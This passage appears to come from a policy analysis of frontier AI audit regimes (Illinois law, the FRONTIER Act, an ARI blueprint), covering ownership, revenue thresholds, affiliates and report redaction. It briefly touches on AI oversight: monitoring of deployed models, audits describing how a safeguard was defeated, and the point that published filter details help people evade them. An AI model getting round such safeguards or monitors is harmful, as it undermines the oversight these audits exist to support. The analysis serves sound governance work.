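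ARI would protect trade secrets in the quarterly filings from public-records requests and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. These protections would not help if someone stole the filings from the government. Monitoring is safest when it sends out very little information. For example, an auditor can learn from a yes-or-no answer whether the approved model is the one in use, or whether an isolated machine has contacted the internet, without learning anything about how the company trains its models.

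## What changes when the company is privately held?

A privately held developer does not have to publish its accounts or name its owners, so a regulator has to ask for facts that a listed company publishes. Fewer developers are privately held than a year ago. Of the five companies that will very probably need an auditor in Illinois, only OpenAI was still private in December 2026.

### Who has listed

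Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for years. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company to list, which is true only if the term is limited to companies that do little besides frontier AI.

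OpenAI keeps postponing its public offering. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that Altman considered September an "ill-advised moment to go public". On November 4 the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it would probably be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027* (UA.News, 2026). Being ready would not commit OpenAI to listing, so it could still be private when the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028. New laboratories usually start out private too, so the problem will continue after OpenAI lists.

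### What comes with a listing

An American listing brings duties that an AI regulator can build on. For a private company, the regulator would have to create something similar.

| Subject | What a listed company provides | What a regulator would need for a private one |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Audited yearly accounts and quarterly reports that anyone can read | A right to demand accounts, with a format and a deadline |
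| Sudden events | Public notice of certain events, usually within four business days | A list of reportable events and an office to receive the reports |
| Board oversight | An audit committee of independent directors, which hires the financial auditor | A rule on which directors receive the safety audit and who may dismiss the auditor |
| Controls | Top executives certify the reports, and the company assesses its controls over the accounts | A named officer who signs for the figures, and records that an outsider can check |

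A privately held developer would usually have audited accounts already, because investors and lenders expect them from private companies too. OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the statement became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it. A regulator should not have to depend on a journalist to see such accounts.

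Some of the protections that come with a stock listing don't apply immediately. A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to assess its internal controls and have an auditor check them. Anthropic's second report will cover 2027 and come out in early 2028, just after the Illinois audit duty begins. Nasdaq also gives newly listed companies up to a year to fill their audit committees with independent directors.

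More importantly, these controls exist to keep errors out of the accounts. A company could pass every test of its controls and still let an AI agent run unsupervised. Anthropic's prospectus does discuss safety at length. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, including the risk that new models will develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them. But these are a company's warnings to investors, and nobody has audited them. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

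### Figures that nobody can look up

Secrecy about revenue hardly matters for OpenAI, whose 2025 revenue was 26 times the Illinois threshold, but it matters for a company near the threshold because the figures in news reports can mislead. Start-ups like to quote "annualised" revenue, which often means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A laboratory that took in $50 million in December can advertise $600 million a year, even if it took in only $300 million during the calendar year that Illinois counts.

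Accountants can also reach different revenue totals from the same sales. Suppose customers pay $520 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud company, which keeps $120 million. The laboratory's revenue is $520 million if the accountants treat it as the seller, and $400 million if they treat the cloud company as the seller. Illinois counts gross revenue, so this choice could determine whether the laboratory needs an audit.

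Spending is harder to check, even at a listed company. The FRONTIER Act's spending test, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. No standard line in a company's accounts matches that definition. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion more in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The total exceeds the $10 billion that helps define the bill's top tier, but it probably includes the cost of running models for customers, which is not development. Anthropic very likely passes the test over 36 months, though these figures alone do not prove it. Alphabet's accounts are even less useful, since they don't show what it cost to train any one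 Gemini model.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, but neither appears to require the figures that determine whether a developer is large. A company that believes it falls below the threshold files nothing. It would be better to require every company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to file its revenue and spending confidentially, after an outside accountant has checked them. The regulator would treat the company as large until it filed. The regulator could also compare the reported spending with invoices from cloud and chip suppliers, which would be hard to hide for a training run of that size.

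### A laboratory that Illinois misses

A hypothetical private laboratory has trained a model above 10^26 operations. It had $400 million in revenue last year and $600 million over the past 36 months. It spent $6 billion on AI development over the same period, and $1.5 billion on training last year. It has no affiliates.

| Scheme | Test | The laboratory's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | More than $500 million in revenue last calendar year | $400 million | No audit |
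| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over 36 months | $600 million and $6 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over 36 months | $600 million and $6 billion | No adequacy assessment |
| ARI blueprint | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | $1.5 billion | Government examination |

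Illinois would still require the laboratory to report critical incidents and publish basic transparency reports. But no outsider would have to check how it handles its risks, even though it spends almost four times its revenue on training. Revenue measures how well a company sells its models, and this company's may be low only because it started selling late.

The three schemes also need very different amounts of checking. To escape the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, the laboratory would have to hide more than $5 billion of spending or at least $550 million of revenue, and a regulator with only rough figures would notice. In Illinois, the $120 million a reseller keeps could determine whether the laboratory must be audited. If the laboratory listed its shares, its audited accounts might confirm the $400 million, and Illinois would still not require an audit.

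### Affiliates and owners

All the revenue tests in the table also count the revenue of affiliates (companies under the same control). If the laboratory's owner also controlled a software business with $150 million in revenue, the total would be $550 million and Illinois would require an audit. Outsiders may not know that the two companies have the same owner. For xAI, SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites counts towards the Illinois test, however little xAI earns from its models.

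Companies with complicated structures are harder to follow. PitchBook (2026) contrasts OpenAI's restructuring into several entities with Anthropic's single corporation. Investors add to the difficulty. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in 2025 costs to Microsoft, which also owns part of it. Both companies are far above the revenue thresholds, so whether Microsoft controls OpenAI makes little difference to whether they are audited. For a small laboratory that gets its computing from a cloud company with a 30 percent stake in it, the same question could determine whether anyone audits it.

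The FRONTIER Act does not define control, and its definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers only control "through an intermediary", whereas the usual legal wording also covers direct control. Taken literally, the definition includes a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but excludes one that owns it directly. A court might read it to include direct control anyway, but Congress could fix the mistake by adding two or three words.

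Ownership statements should help regulators find these links. From January 1, 2027, a large developer in Illinois must tell the state who its "beneficial owners" are, meaning the people or companies that own or control it even if the shares are in another name. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if ownership changes or the information changes materially.

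Under the FRONTIER Act, a private developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did at any time in the past five years. A listed developer would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more. The penalty for a missing or false statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times the Illinois figure. The higher threshold for listed developers is easier to justify because securities law already makes most shareholders with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares identify themselves.

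But a list of big shareholders can miss the people who control a company. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 percent of it, according to The Paypers, or 1.4 percent each on average. A 5 percent rule would probably have left them all out while the company was private. Anthropic gave a company owned by the founders a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust generally elects a majority of the directors. The FRONTIER Act does not say whether voting rights without a claim on profits count as an "interest". A better form would require companies to list who holds the votes and who can appoint or remove directors.

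### Who reacts to a bad audit

Shareholders in a listed company can sell within minutes of reading a bad audit, or sue if the company misled them. At a private company, most people have no shares to sell, and those who do may find them hard to sell quickly. The regulator therefore can't rely as much on investors to put pressure on the company after a bad audit.

That help has limits. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13 percent on November 24, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) identified no clear cause. A price that moves that far for no obvious reason is a poor guide to safety. Anthropic's public shareholders also cannot outvote its founders. Investors may even oppose a delay that a regulator wants, because delaying a model delays revenue.

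Private investors can have more influence when a company needs money. OpenAI was seeking new funds in the autumn of 2026, and a large investor could have refused to invest until it saw a full safety report. But that investor would have little reason to publicise a bad report, because doing so would reduce the value of its own stake. The public can still press a private company through customers, employees and elected officials, but only if it learns what the auditor found. Publication rules therefore matter more for a private developer.

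### Secrets in the report

A financial auditor's opinion is short and mostly uses standard wording, and the evidence behind it stays private. A safety audit might have to explain how someone defeated a safeguard, and there is no settled practice on how much of that to publish. Much can be withheld, as when Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November study.

The FRONTIER Act has different rules for its two examinations. In a compliance audit, the developer may redact the public report for the same reasons as in Illinois, such as trade secrets and national security, and also to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". It must justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But another clause entitles the Under Secretary only to the redacted version on request, so the drafters need to choose between the two clauses. The Attorney General, who would have to sue over a violation,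 gets the redacted version.

The rules for adequacy assessments are better. The IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The public version may leave out only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect similar kinds of information. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. The bill provides no such review for compliance audits. Members of the public cannot start a review or get the full report through a freedom-of-information request.

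A developer may also stop a compliance auditor from taking notes or removing copies. Keeping the notes in a locked room at the developer's offices would protect secrets without making the auditor work from memory.

Morrison Foerster says Illinois requires developers to send the state only a redacted copy of the report, but the National Law Review (2026) says the state receives the full version.

The ground for redaction most open to abuse is "risk-prevention mechanisms". Publishing exactly how a filter works would help people get round it, but readers most need to know whether it works. Under securities law, a listed company can black out parts of a major contract it files, but not the parts that matter to investors, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. An AI law could follow this precedent and let a developer hide how a safeguard works, but not the fact that it failed.

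### If OpenAI lists

A listing would show regulators OpenAI's revenue, main subsidiaries and largest shareholders, but not how much it spends on training or how good its safety framework is. Regulators might also have to wait for the financial information, because a company can prepare a listing in private. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on June 1, 2026, and the public version appeared almost five months later.

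Listing on a stock exchange also creates new problems for safety audits. Illinois gives developers 30 days to publish an audit after receiving it. During that time, employees and auditors who have read a damaging report know something that could move the share price. Trading on that information would usually be illegal, but a shorter deadline would reduce the temptation to trade and the risk of leaks.

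The second problem is the auditor's independence. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Once a developer's shares are in common index funds, an audit firm may own a tiny part of its client through its pension plan. Financial regulators generally tolerate small holdings through diversified funds, and an AI law should specify whether it allows them.

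An audit law should not depend on whether a company is publicly listed, because a company chooses when to list and can later go private again. ARI proposes reports on automated research that follow the timetable of securities filings, but it would require them from every covered developer, listed or not.
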